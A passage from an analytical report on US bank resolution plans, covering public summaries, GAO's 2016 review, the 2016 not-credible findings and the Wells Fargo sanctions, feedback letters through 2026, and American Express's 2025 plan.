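The assurances in the 2015 summaries were no more reliable than the earlier ones. The first-wave banks generally stated or implied that their plans would work in a reasonable time, without systemic disruption or taxpayer help. JPMorgan had written almost the same thing in 2012, before the agencies found serious weaknesses in all eleven banks' plans. FindKnowDo's *Federal Banking Regulators Post Public Segments of Resolution Plans* noted that the agencies posted the new summaries before they had finished reviewing the plans. For about nine months, readers had only the banks' own assurances. In April 2016 the agencies jointly found five of the plans not credible.

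Some bankers were more cautious in private. Around half of the larger filers and outside stakeholders that GAO interviewed did not expect that companies could follow their plans as a playbook in a real failure. Officials at one first-wave bank said planning had been useful but the plan itself probably would not be. These doubts do not necessarily contradict the public statements, since a plan can be sound for the scenario it assumes and still not fit the actual crisis, but a creditor would have wanted to know about them.

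One first-wave company expected its fuller 2015 summary to bring more questions from shareholders and prepared for them, but it saw no increase in inquiries or comments. This suggests that poor quality was not the only reason investors had ignored the early summaries.

### JPMorgan Chase's public sections from 2012 to 2025

JPMorgan's later filings show how far the public sections departed from the 2012 model. The page numbers in the table come from the bank's tables of contents. The 2015 document is not directly comparable with the others because it covers the IDI plans of the group's two national banks, while the others cover the whole group.

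| Public section | Contents run to | Treatment of failure | Financial information |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012, whole group | Page 28 | Strategy is the last of eleven items | Group totals and results by region, largely from the annual report |
| September 2015, two insured banks | Page 53 | Plans for an FDIC receivership | Includes funding sources, liquid assets and the face value of derivatives |
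| 2017, whole group | Page 152, then a glossary | Comes first, with 60 pages on why the bank is "resolvable" | 16 pages of required disclosures at the end |
| 2019, whole group | Page 134, then a glossary | Comes first, with 49 pages on the same theme | 14 pages at the end |
| 2025, whole group | Page 102, then a glossary | Overview of the business does not begin until page 62 | 12 pages at the end |

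The section that JPMorgan Chase (2015) wrote for its two insured banks already contained the extra material, with a heading on how the material entities were connected. The change is much clearer in the group filings that followed. In their April 2016 letter, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) told the bank to explain publicly in its 2016 submission how it would fix the shortcomings they had found. JPMorgan Chase's *Resolution Plan Public Filing* (2016) accordingly opened with the submission itself, then turned to governance and liquidity rather than an overview of the business.

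A year later the public section was more than five times as long as the first one. JPMorgan Chase (2017) had separate chapters on its single point of entry strategy and on the challenges the plan might face in practice. It also included 17 pages of frequently asked questions and six pages on what the bank had done to make itself easier to resolve. JPMorgan Chase (2019) was shorter but kept the same structure.

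JPMorganChase (2025) was shorter again, by about a third compared with the 2017 version, perhaps because it accompanied a targeted plan instead of a full one. The bank described the document as a summary of its detailed, confidential plan, whereas the 2012 version was closer to a summary of the bank's annual report.

The official purpose of the summaries had also become more ambitious. When the agencies released this and 63 other public sections that August, they wrote in *Federal Reserve Board and FDIC release public sections of resolution plans* (2025) that they required the summaries "to foster transparency". In 2011 they had mainly wanted to separate harmless information from sensitive information.

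Longer summaries did not necessarily make the strategy easier to check. Single point of entry depends on the subsidiaries having enough capital and cash to stay open after the parent fails. The rule puts each entity's needs in distress in the confidential section, and the 2015 instructions called only for a general description of each entity's funding sources. A bank can therefore meet its public obligations by explaining at length why its subsidiaries would survive, without publishing the estimates a reader would need to test that explanation. The headings of 2017 and 2019 also read like advocacy, as one would expect from a bank making the case for its own plan.

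### The GAO review

Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, asked GAO to examine how the agencies reviewed the plans. GAO worked on this from November 2014 to April 2016. Its auditors studied the agencies' internal procedures, working papers, board minutes and feedback to companies. They interviewed 25 companies (10 of the 18 largest or most complex filers and 15 of the 120 others) and 20 outside stakeholders, such as bankruptcy lawyers, investors, rating agencies and academics. The sample was partly random, but GAO cautioned that its results did not represent all filers. The findings on timing and internal procedure are firmer because they rest on the agencies' own documents.

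Slow feedback was a serious problem. The 2011 rule required a new plan every year, but the agencies took 5 to 13 months to respond, and about 9 on average. That left a company roughly three months before its next plan was due. FDIC officials said companies could need up to three months just to get internal approval, so after an average wait a bank might have no time to act on the criticism. Federal Reserve officials thought companies should ideally have six months.

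The delay came mainly from deciding how to respond to problems in the plans and how to word the feedback. Staff at each agency generally needed about two months to review the companies' plans one by one and another two to compare selected issues across them. Federal Reserve officials said that reaching agreement with the FDIC added some time. For the first wave's 2013 plans, the agencies had not set a target date for sending joint feedback.

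Late feedback was expensive for companies already spending heavily on their plans. Nine of the larger filers gave GAO estimates of a plan's cost, ranging from about $500,000 to about $105 million, although the lowest figure covered only outside advisers and the highest included projects to improve the company's systems. Nearly all the larger filers nonetheless said the requirement cost them no more than other major banking rules, such as stress tests.

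GAO's other main criticism was that the agencies had not disclosed how they judged plans. FDIC officials told GAO that their framework had three basic questions: whether the plan would work, whether the company could carry it out, and whether the company had made resolution planning part of its governance. The Federal Reserve was still developing its own framework. After the two agencies disagreed in August 2014, outsiders had reason to ask whether both were applying the same standard, but GAO pointed out that outsiders had no way of knowing.

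The FDIC considered its framework confidential. GAO argued that both agencies already published the manuals their examiners used, and that an abbreviated framework would be similar. This seems right, because three general questions reveal nothing about any bank, and the usual worry about candor does not apply to a regulator's own criteria. Banks might tailor their plans to the criteria, which is the best argument for withholding them, but GAO wanted banks to use the framework to find and fix weaknesses in their plans.

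The agencies had also excused many smaller companies from most of the requirements without publishing their criteria. They let 61 companies file reduced plans in 2014 and 90 in 2015. Officials said that explaining how they applied the criteria could reveal confidential information. GAO noted that without the criteria, a company could not know what it would have to change to qualify, and the public could not tell whether the agencies treated companies consistently.

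In its report of April 12, 2016, GAO recommended that the agencies disclose information about their assessment frameworks, disclose some of the criteria for reduced plans, and change the annual cycle so that companies would have time to use the feedback. It did not recommend fuller public sections or the publication of letters to individual banks.

The agencies accepted all three of GAO's recommendations. They had replied to a draft in March, according to American Banker's *Regulators agree living will process is flawed needs changes*, and promised to publish the information needed to understand their frameworks. They acted on two of the recommendations in April 2016, when they gave eight American banks an extra year before their next full plans and published an assessment framework together with their letters to those banks. They acted on the third in June, when they published their criteria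 for reduced plans, which applied to foreign banks with limited American operations and less than $50 billion in American assets. GAO later recorded all three recommendations as implemented.

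## Five plans judged not credible, April 2016 to April 2017

On April 13, 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly found resolution plans not credible for the first time. JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY Mellon) had filed the plans in July 2015. In *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016), the Federal Reserve and FDIC gave the five banks until October 1 to fix the deficiencies or risk sanctions.

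The agencies disagreed about two other banks. The FDIC alone found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and the Federal Reserve alone found Morgan Stanley's plan not credible. The FDIC had been the stricter agency in every dispute in 2014 and early 2015, so the Morgan Stanley split suggests that the agencies now disagreed about particular plans and not only about how strict to be. Because the agencies made no joint finding against either bank, both had until July 2017 to fix the problems in their plans. Citigroup had the same deadline, although neither agency had found its plan not credible. The agencies had not yet finished reviewing the 2015 plans of four European banks.

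In August 2014 outsiders had learned only that eleven plans shared certain faults. This time the Federal Reserve published the letters to all eight American banks, with some passages blacked out, so anyone could read what the regulators thought was wrong with a particular bank's plan. The agencies also explained publicly how they had assessed the plans, and published guidance for the full plans due on July 1, 2017.

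### The assessment framework

In the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, the agencies named seven main things they had looked at:

- capital: whether the bank could recapitalize the subsidiaries that its strategy needed
- liquidity: whether it could forecast how much cash each subsidiary would need, and have the cash in the right place
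- governance mechanisms: whether directors would learn of trouble in time, and when they would file for bankruptcy
- operational capabilities: whether payments, information systems and shared services would keep running
- legal entity rationalization: whether the bank was simplifying its structure and had businesses it could realistically sell
- derivatives and trading: whether it could shrink or wind down its trading without hurting the wider financial system
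- responsiveness: whether it had acted on earlier feedback

Each agency had some teams that reviewed one bank's whole plan and others that compared a single issue across banks. The two agencies then reconciled their findings. They wanted each bank's strategy to work across a range of failure scenarios and market conditions. If a bank could not show progress on a criticism from 2014, that alone could count as a deficiency. The agencies also warned that a plan with more deficiencies did not necessarily need more work to fix.

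The framework lists the subjects of the review but not the standard a plan must meet. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb complained in *Judgment on 2015 Domestic First Wave Resolution Plans* (2016) that the agencies had not precisely defined either "deficiency" or "shortcoming". Governance triggers are an example. These are measurable events, such as a fall in cash below a set level, that oblige managers or directors to act. In their summary of the letters, the Federal Reserve and FDIC criticized the triggers of Citigroup, JPMorgan and Bank of America, but treated the weakness as a deficiency only at JPMorgan and Bank of America. They gave part of the reason for JPMorgan, whose strategy relied heavily on filing for bankruptcy at the right moment, but readers still could not tell how much better Citigroup's triggers were.

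### The deficiencies at each bank

The five banks had sixteen deficiencies between them. The most common subject was legal structure, although the Lincoln Daily News described the deficiencies as largely about liquidity, governance and operations.

| Subject | What was missing, in general terms | Banks with a deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | Usable rules for simplifying the group, or progress in applying them | BNY Mellon, JPMorgan, State Street, Wells Fargo |
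| Operations | A complete record of services that subsidiaries share, and arrangements to keep them running | BNY Mellon (two deficiencies), State Street, Wells Fargo |
| Liquidity | Sound estimates of the cash that subsidiaries would need | Bank of America, JPMorgan, State Street |
| Governance | Specific triggers for action or, at Wells Fargo, reliable checks on the plan's figures | Bank of America, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo |
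| Capital | Realistic assumptions about the capital needed to carry out the strategy | State Street |
| Derivatives and trading | A way to shrink the trading business if other firms stopped dealing with it | JPMorgan |

Bank of America's plan had two deficiencies, both in how the parent company would support its subsidiaries before filing for bankruptcy. Under single point of entry, only the parent goes bankrupt, so it must send capital and cash to its subsidiaries before it runs out. The agencies found that the bank could not properly estimate how much cash the subsidiaries would need, and that it lacked adequate triggers for sending it or for filing for bankruptcy on time. The bank had to produce better estimates by October, but for the triggers it needed only a detailed plan for putting them in place.

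BNY Mellon is mainly a custodian, meaning it holds and administers securities for other investors. It had $28.5 trillion of assets in its care, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's letter to the bank (2016). The bank had not finished identifying the services its subsidiaries shared, and had only recently begun checking that it had documented them properly. Its rules for simplifying its structure were adequate, but it had not applied them throughout the group.

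BNY Mellon's strategy relied on a bridge bank, and the agencies had three objections to it:

- The bank had assumed that its two main insured banks would fail together. One of them had so much equity that it might well survive.
- The bank had not shown how its foreign deposits could move to the bridge bank without breaking the rule that the FDIC must resolve a bank at the least cost to the deposit insurance fund.
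- The bank had not worked out the legal and practical problems of moving clients' securities, some of them held abroad.

The agencies let BNY Mellon either answer these objections or choose another strategy.

JPMorgan's plan had four deficiencies. Its rules for simplifying the group left managers free to put everyday business needs ahead of an orderly failure. For example, its main bank owned the group's British securities dealer through a chain of other companies, which could delay new capital reaching the dealer. The Federal Reserve and FDIC also thought JPMorgan's proposed sales of businesses were too few and too vague. For one sale, the bank had adequately analyzed only one obstacle, its contracts with key vendors, and put off the rest until "the time of the transaction".

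JPMorgan planned to shrink its trading business in an orderly way after the parent went bankrupt. The agencies pointed out that it had not analyzed what would happen if credit rating agencies downgraded its dealers and other firms refused to trade with them. Its instructions for directors listed many actions for the final weeks before bankruptcy but did not tie them to triggers, so the directors might not act in time. The agencies described the fourth deficiency, in liquidity, in the most detail.

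State Street, another custodian, was the only bank with a deficiency in capital. In its projections, its subsidiaries did not stay "well-capitalized", a regulatory standard, throughout the resolution. According to Cleary Gottlieb, it had also assumed reductions in risky assets that it did not adequately support. The bank had to identify its shared services and show which businesses relied on them. The agencies said it was not enough to state that the bank and its subsidiaries provided all of these services. Its estimates of cash needs and its rules for a simpler structure were also deficient.

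Wells Fargo's first deficiency concerned material errors in its financial figures, which it had to resubmit. In their letter, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) wrote that the original figures for liquid assets were inconsistent with the bank's own account of how it might fail. They concluded that senior managers might not have reviewed the plan properly. Wells Fargo had corrected the figures before the agencies' decision, but as Cleary Gottlieb noted, the agencies objected that it had not caught the errors before filing.

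Wells Fargo's strategy was to split its main bank into regional units and sell them. This required knowing which services, staff and technology each unit would need, but the bank had not finished identifying the services. Its rules for simplifying the group were also too vague. It was the only one of the eight banks without any shortcomings, which illustrates the agencies' warning about counting weaknesses.

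The agencies had split on Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, so their letters to those two banks could list only shortcomings. They had to reissue Morgan Stanley's letter because they had mistakenly labeled one weakness a deficiency. Their separate summary strongly suggested where the dissenting agency saw the problem. At Goldman Sachs the main weaknesses were in derivatives and in estimating cash needs after bankruptcy, and at Morgan Stanley the weakness was in its cash position.

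### What the agencies blacked out

The agencies left most of their own opinions in the letters and removed facts about the banks. In JPMorgan's letter they deleted dollar amounts, the names of branches and affiliates, passages quoted from the plan, and details of the businesses the bank might sell. They also cut part of the praise, so readers learned that JPMorgan "has reduced" something but not what. Wells Fargo's letter has few deletions, but they include the number of regional units the bank would split into and the wording of some of its rules on legal structure.

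The heaviest deletions are in the part of BNY Mellon's letter about intraday credit, which a bank extends and recovers within the same day so that clients can settle their trades. The bank had assumed that after a failure it could limit demand for this credit by imposing a requirement, but the agencies deleted the description of that requirement. They left in their concern about the effect on financial markets, given the bank's dominant role in clearing trades in US government securities. Readers can see that the agencies objected but cannot judge whether the objection was sound. The secrecy may have been justified, since clients who knew exactly what the bank would demand of them in a crisis might leave at the first sign of trouble.

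In 2011, banks had asked for both their commercial secrets and supervisors' opinions of the banks to be kept confidential. In these letters, the agencies mostly published their opinions while withholding commercial secrets.

### Reactions

The banks responded politely and promised to fix their plans. JPMorgan reported its quarterly earnings on the morning of the announcement. According to American Banker, Marianne Lake, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the bank was "disappointed" and expected significant work, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told them, "We have tons of liquidity." Dimon's statement did not address the main criticism, which was about how the bank estimated its subsidiaries' needs and whether the cash would be available to them.

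Wells Fargo (2016) was also disappointed, but called the feedback "constructive and valuable". Michael Corbat, Citigroup's chief executive, was pleased that the bank had no deficiencies to report. Bank of America (2016) told investors about the finding in a securities filing. Banks could now discuss the agencies' feedback openly with their shareholders.

Zach Fox, a writer at the financial news and data company SNL Financial, reported a mild reaction from investors and analysts, many of whom apparently expected the banks to fix their plans. That view was reasonable because the agencies had threatened sanctions but not imposed any.

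FDIC chairman Gruenberg (2016), in *Determinations and Feedback on Resolution Plans*, called the findings a significant step toward making large banks show that they could fail at no cost to taxpayers. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, in its *AFR Press Statement on Resolution Plan Release* (2016), welcomed a "positive step" but had "major doubts" that the largest banks could be made safe to fail unless they became much smaller and simpler.

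The coalition also said, incorrectly, that the findings had started the two-year period that could lead to a breakup of the banks. That period begins when the agencies impose restrictions, and in April 2016 they had not imposed any.

### The objection about unpublished criteria

The agencies published their framework on the same day as their decisions on the plans, nine months after the banks had filed them. The banks had therefore written the plans without seeing the framework, a problem GAO had raised in its report the day before.

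The agencies answered the objection only indirectly, by listing in the background section of their letters the guidance each bank had already received. This included the five obstacles published in April 2013, an individual letter in 2014 and further instructions in February 2015. In the 2014 letters, the agencies had explicitly warned the banks that they might find the next plans not credible without demonstrable progress. Agency staff had also been available to answer questions.

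The agencies had already raised the issues behind some of the deficiencies. They had told JPMorgan in 2014 to develop rules for a simpler legal structure. They had also told BNY Mellon and Wells Fargo to make sure that shared services would continue, and had asked BNY Mellon for an analysis of how it would move clients' securities. The need for accurate figures was clear even without a published framework.

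The evidence of earlier instructions is weaker for liquidity and trading. The banks knew that they had to estimate their cash needs and justify their assumptions. But the agencies' letter to JPMorgan set out a detailed method for estimating cash needs without citing any earlier document that had required it. The agencies also cited no earlier request for the missing analysis of what would happen if other firms stopped trading with JPMorgan's dealers. The bank may have received such instructions in private correspondence, but outsiders could not check. On these points, JPMorgan had reason to feel that it knew what the agencies were asking but not what they would accept as an adequate answer.

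Cleary Gottlieb called the verdict on Wells Fargo's plan particularly surprising, because the feedback on the bank's 2014 plan had been positive. But the agencies had listed shortcomings in the 2014 plan and required the bank to address them in 2015.

For the next round, the agencies removed most of the uncertainty by publishing their guidance more than fourteen months before the plans were due. As Cleary Gottlieb summarized it, the banks had to:

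- estimate the cash position of each material entity over at least 30 days
- set triggers for supporting subsidiaries and for filing for bankruptcy
- analyze whether creditors could challenge the parent's payments to its subsidiaries before bankruptcy
- have systems ready by July 2017 that could quickly produce data on each legal entity
- keep up-to-date records for possible buyers of the businesses they might sell

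The five banks with large trading businesses also had to show how they could wind down their derivatives, with estimates of the cost.

Cleary Gottlieb, writing for its clients, now objected that the agencies were being too specific. It called their combined demands "the most prescriptive and intrusive supervisory approach yet seen". It worried mainly that fixed triggers and a structure designed for bankruptcy could leave a bank less able to adapt to an unexpected crisis. That is plausible, though the firm had no example of it.

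The procedural objection was stronger. In late 2015 the Federal Reserve had proposed a rule on how much long-term debt and capital banks should have available to absorb losses, and had asked the public whether American groups should have to place some of this inside their subsidiaries. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the new guidance in effect required them to do so "without further notice and comment". The banks could now read the criteria in advance, but they had not been able to comment on them as they could have on a proposed formal rule.

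### JPMorgan's liquidity deficiency from finding to repair

JPMorgan's plan required the parent to put a large sum of cash into its subsidiaries just before filing for bankruptcy. The agencies redacted the amount. Part of the money was in foreign entities, including a branch where the parent had deposits. If local authorities feared the group was failing, they might keep the money there to protect local creditors, a step called *ring-fencing*. The parent might then be unable to support the subsidiaries that were supposed to stay open.

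The agencies told JPMorgan to calculate each material entity's position separately. It had to subtract the cash that would probably flow out from the entity's high-quality liquid assets (cash and securities that are easy to sell), treating affiliates as if they were outside companies. It could not assume that one subsidiary's surplus would be available to another. An example with invented figures, in billions of dollars, shows how much this matters:

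| Subsidiary | Liquid assets | Net outflows | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| B | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| C | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| All three | 28 | 30 | −2 |

If cash moved freely within the group, the group would need another $2 billion. Under the agencies' method it needs $6 billion, the sum of A's and C's deficits, because B's surplus may be trapped in B. JPMorgan had to hold enough liquid assets to cover the total of such deficits. It had to divide them between the subsidiaries and the parent, because cash in a subsidiary is safer from ring-fencing elsewhere, while the parent can send its cash wherever an unexpected need arises.

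A second calculation covered the period after the parent's bankruptcy. JPMorgan had given daily cash flows for only the first three days after the filing and had left out some payments between affiliates, such as collateral on derivatives trades. The agencies wanted an estimate of each entity's minimum cash and peak daily needs until the group was stable. The bank's directors would use this estimate to decide when the parent had to file, so correcting it was also part of fixing the deficiency in governance.

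JPMorgan had to build the new models, explain what it had changed in its funding, and compare the results of the old and new versions of the first calculation. It responded by October 1. Its public filing had a ten-page overview of the submission and a chapter on liquidity. On December 13 the agencies announced that the bank had adequately corrected its deficiencies.

An outsider could therefore follow the problem from the agencies' criticism to their judgment of the bank's fix, which had not been possible after the private letters of 2014. But the agencies asked the bank only to explain its actions publicly, not to publish the comparison of the two models, so the public could not check whether the new numbers were good enough.

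### The October submissions

All eight banks filed by October 1. The agencies posted the public portions on October 4, according to A&O Shearman's *US Federal Banking Agencies Release Public Sections of Resolution Plans* (2016). The five banks with deficiencies had to explain publicly how they had dealt with them, and banks with shortcomings had to describe in general terms what they planned to do about them, neither of which the 2011 rule had required.

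State Street's *2016 Submission* (2016) followed the agencies' letter closely, so readers could compare each criticism with the bank's reply. The bank devoted 18 pages to its deficiencies and another eight to its one shortcoming, in governance. It also warned readers that its failure scenario was hypothetical.

Bank of America was more confident. Its *2016 Public Executive Summary* (2016) described the bank's repairs to both deficiencies and its progress on three shortcomings. It also gave the familiar assurance that the bank could go through a quick, orderly bankruptcy without government support, but readers now had the agencies' list of what needed fixing.

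The agencies decided that four of the five banks had fixed the deficiencies in their 2015 plans. In *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), the Federal Reserve and FDIC stressed that this decision covered only the deficiencies they had jointly identified, and did not mean that the banks had dealt with their shortcomings or would pass in 2017. The Federal Reserve again published letters to the five banks, this time describing the steps they had taken.

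Four banks had thus fixed the problems in their plans to the agencies' satisfaction in under six months, including some that the agencies had been raising since 2014. It is unclear from this episode whether publishing the letters helped, because the agencies published their criticism on the same day that they first made a joint finding, which carried a deadline and possible sanctions. The threat of sanctions alone may have been enough.

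### The restrictions on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo had also filed its response on time and published it in its *Resolution Plan Public Section*. The agencies decided that the bank had fixed the deficiency in governance but not those in shared services and legal structure. Citing the nature of the remaining deficiencies and the risk they posed to an orderly resolution, the agencies imposed sanctions under section 165(d) for the first time.

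From December 13, 2016, Wells Fargo could not establish international bank entities or acquire any nonbank subsidiary. It had to file another revision by March 31, 2017. If that revision also failed, the agencies would cap its nonbank and broker-dealer assets at their September 30, 2016 level. The two-year period before a possible forced sale had also begun.

These limits were fairly mild for a bank whose main business was ordinary banking in the United States. They prevented certain kinds of expansion but did not require the bank to shrink or hold more capital. But they did stop the bank from making its structure more complicated in the areas the agencies had named while it was still working out how to simplify that structure.

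The failure was unexpected because many people had considered Wells Fargo the easiest large bank to resolve. In American Banker's *Why Wells Failed Its Second Living Will Test*, a former FDIC official suggested that the bank had started further behind than the others in April and might have devoted fewer resources to the work. This was an outsider's guess, but the errors in the 2015 plan are consistent with that explanation. The bank may also have been complacent about planning because its business was simple.

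The Federal Reserve and FDIC accepted Wells Fargo's third attempt and lifted the restrictions on April 24, 2017, a little over four months after imposing them (*Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). Wells Fargo (2017) said it was finalizing its next full plan, due that July. The decision came a day before a shareholder meeting that Fox Business's *Fed, FDIC Say Wells Fargo 'Remediated Deficiencies' in 2015 Living Will* described as potentially contentious because of an unrelated scandal over the bank's sales practices.

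## Published feedback letters from 2017 to 2026

The agencies have not jointly found a deficiency in the plan of any of the eight American GSIBs since April 2017, when they lifted the restrictions on Wells Fargo. They still publish their letters, now as a routine last step in each review. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2019* (2019) lists letters to all eight GSIBs and several foreign banks, along with template letters that each went to a group of filers.

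Most filers now get a template feedback letter. In 2026 the agencies announced feedback for 79 banking organizations. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026), 14 received individual letters and 65 received one of three templates, including 53 foreign banks that all received the same one. A template is reasonable when the agencies have no comments specific to a bank, but it doesn't help outsiders distinguish between the banks that received it.

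### Five rounds of findings on the GSIBs

The agencies reviewed the GSIBs' plans five times in this period. Two of those reviews covered targeted plans, which contain less material than full plans.

| Plans filed | Type of plan | Findings announced | Joint deficiencies | GSIBs with shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Full | December 19, 2017 | None | Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo |
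| July 2019 | Full | December 17, 2019 | None | Bank of America, BNY Mellon, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, State Street, Wells Fargo |
| July 2021 | Targeted | November 23, 2022 | None | Citigroup |
| July 2023 | Full | June 21, 2024 | None (the FDIC alone found one, at Citigroup) | Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase |
| July 2025 | Targeted | May 22, 2026 | None | None |

The agencies found shortcomings at four, six, one, four and zero banks in successive rounds. The counts of one and zero came from targeted plans, and the other three from full plans. The clearest drop was in deficiencies, from sixteen in the 2015 plans to none in the 2017 plans.

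The subjects of the criticism changed more than the numbers did. In 2016 some banks had not finished identifying the services that their subsidiaries shared. In 2019 the agencies found shortcomings at six banks because they doubted that the banks could reliably produce, under stress, the data needed to carry out their strategies, such as the capital and liquidity of each important subsidiary. Citigroup's shortcoming in the next round also concerned its data. By then the agencies were focusing less on whether a bank had documented its plans and more on whether it could carry them out.

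Feedback was still sometimes slow, one of GAO's main complaints in 2016. The agencies took less than six months to announce their findings on the 2017 and 2019 plans, but almost 17 months for the 2021 plans, which left Citigroup about seven months before its next plan was due. The two later rounds each took between ten and twelve months. Banks can manage these delays because they now file every two years, but until the findings are announced, the public has only the banks' own summaries.

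### The 2024 finding on derivatives

In June 2024 the agencies announced that they had found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan would unwind their derivatives. These banks all have large trading businesses and plan to keep their subsidiaries open if the parent company goes bankrupt. Their dealers would have to close out or transfer a huge number of contracts, or wait for them to expire, and would need enough cash and capital to last until they finished.

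The amount they would need depends on the markets at the time. Suppose a dealer holds thousands of interest rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a rate that moves with the market. The bank's plan might assume that rates fall in the crisis. If they rise by two percentage points instead, contracts that were worth money to the dealer could become debts. Other firms would then ask for more collateral, and the dealer might have to pay someone to take over contracts it had expected to sell.

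The agencies tested the banks' methods under conditions other than those assumed in the plans and found material limitations. This is a serious weakness because no real crisis will match the hypothetical one. Directors of a failing bank need a new estimate within days, based on actual prices, to decide when the parent must file for bankruptcy. If the bank can do the calculation only for its plan's scenario, the directors may not be able to use the result.

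Both agencies graded the weakness as a shortcoming at Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. At Citigroup, the FDIC considered it a deficiency but the Federal Reserve considered it a shortcoming, so the official grade was a shortcoming. Like the other three banks, Citigroup had to address the problem in its July 2025 plan. A joint finding of a deficiency would have brought an earlier deadline and possible sanctions.

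The agencies had split in a similar way over Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in 2016, and they disclosed the disagreement in both years. The four banks looked equally weak by their official grades in 2024, but the FDIC's view gave creditors reason to worry more about Citigroup. The agencies could share that view without revealing anything about the bank's trading positions.

### The letters of May 2026

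The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports that the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the July 2025 plans of the eight GSIBs and 56 foreign banks, and that all four banks had satisfactorily addressed their derivatives weaknesses. The law firm Moore & Van Allen called the result a "marked departure from past practice", because at least some GSIBs had received a shortcoming in every earlier cycle.

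In the 2024 letters, the agencies also asked for changes unrelated to derivatives planning. According to Moore & Van Allen's summary, they wanted each bank to have an "assurance framework", a set of procedures for testing whether its resolution capabilities work and reporting the results. They also wanted better analysis of the regulatory approvals a bank would need, including foreign ones, and backup ways to raise capital and cash and move them to subsidiaries if the planned amounts proved too small.

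According to the firm, the agencies found in 2026 that the banks had largely done these things. The banks had shown in exercises that they could speed up asset sales, delay less important payments and draw on backup sources of cash. They had strengthened the independent review of their own capabilities and made what the agencies called "considerable effort" to identify obstacles abroad and ways around them.

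For the derivatives weaknesses, the agencies cited confirmation by the banks' independent risk managers and internal auditors. These employees work for the banks, though not for the trading desks they check. An outsider has less reason to rely on their confirmation than on a test by the agencies, whose testing had first shown the limits of the banks' methods.

The agencies gave most of the GSIBs only two general instructions for their next full plans, due in 2027. The banks should keep improving their assurance frameworks and backup strategies, and should take account of changes in markets and in their own businesses. An outsider can therefore learn little from the letters about how the banks compare. The public announcement in August 2014 was also of little help, because the agencies described the differences between banks only in private letters. In 2026, though, the agencies may have had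 fewer differences to report.

### American Express's summary and the agencies' letter

American Express filed resolution plans between 2013 and 2017. Regulators made no finding of "not credible" on its December 2015 plan or those of 15 other regional and credit card banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators Clear Living Wills for Regional, Card Banks* (2017). The 2019 rule excused American Express from filing, but it had to resume after moving in August 2024 into Category III, a regulatory class mostly for banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve (2025) released the public section of its new plan on October 23, 2025, along with those of 14 other banks.

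The public section of American Express's *2025 Resolution Plan* (2025) is 27 pages long. It follows the order of the eleven items in the 2011 rule, as JPMorgan's first summary did in 2012, so the strategy doesn't appear until pages 25 and 26. The company adds an introduction and a final page on improvements.

The strategy is to sell the whole group to one buyer. The parent company and its main operating subsidiary would file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. The FDIC would take over the group's only insured bank and move its assets and all its deposits into a bridge bank. Three service companies, which hold assets such as trademarks and fraud models, would stay out of insolvency proceedings. The bankrupt companies and the FDIC would then sell their parts of the group together.

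American Express gives a sensible business reason for this. It issues cards, signs up merchants and runs the network that connects them, and it argues that these businesses are worth much more together than apart. It expects the buyer to be a large global financial institution and explains in a paragraph why such a buyer would be interested. It has alternative strategies but describes them only in the confidential plan. It does not expect any of the alternative sales to bring in more money or cost the deposit insurance fund less.

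American Express had $271 billion in assets at the end of 2024, and few companies could buy a group of that size quickly, especially if the crisis that caused its failure had also hurt other large banks. The strategy also depends on the FDIC and a bankruptcy court completing a joint sale, although they work under different laws. American Express argues that everyone would cooperate because a joint sale would bring the highest price. It says little about what would happen if no single buyer came forward.

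The company's page on strengthening the plan lists steps it has taken since 2017. The company wrote playbooks, prepared a virtual data room for potential buyers, changed contracts so that services would continue in bankruptcy, merged two insured banks and closed a branch in the Cayman Islands. The page does not list the obstacles that remain, and the rule does not require it to.

The Fed and FDIC were less confident in American Express's plan than the company was. *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026), published in American Banker, reported that the agencies doubted the plan's feasibility but had found no formal deficiency in it or in the other 14 plans. Of the five American banks in that group, only American Express received its own letter.

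The fullest public description of the agencies' position comes from Jonathan Gould, who voted against the letter. Gould is the Comptroller of the Currency, so he heads the OCC and sits on the FDIC's board. He had abstained on the GSIB letters in May (OCC, 2026). *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026) reports his objection that the agencies were telling the company to address significant concerns about its strategy without detailing them or explaining what might happen if it did not. The agencies could still act more severely if the next plan left the concerns unaddressed. Gould also thought the options most likely to protect the company would be costly and inappropriate for it, and he complained that the feedback raised the possibility of a large-scale restructuring.

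Someone who read only the summary would have thought that American Express had a workable plan and some alternatives it would probably not need. They would not have known that both regulators had serious doubts about the strategy, or that the company might face pressure to change its structure. This information is useful to anyone who lends to American Express, but lenders had to wait eleven months for it.

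The letter still did not make the reason for the doubts clear. The reliance on a single buyer is an obvious possible reason, and Gould's remark about restructuring would fit it, but nothing he disclosed confirms it. In 2016 the agencies had published three specific objections to BNY Mellon's use of a bridge bank, so both the bank and the public could see what it needed to address. If Gould is right about the American Express letter, neither the company nor its creditors got that kind of detail. He criticizes the whole process and has reason to stress its faults, but he was describing a document that he had to vote on.

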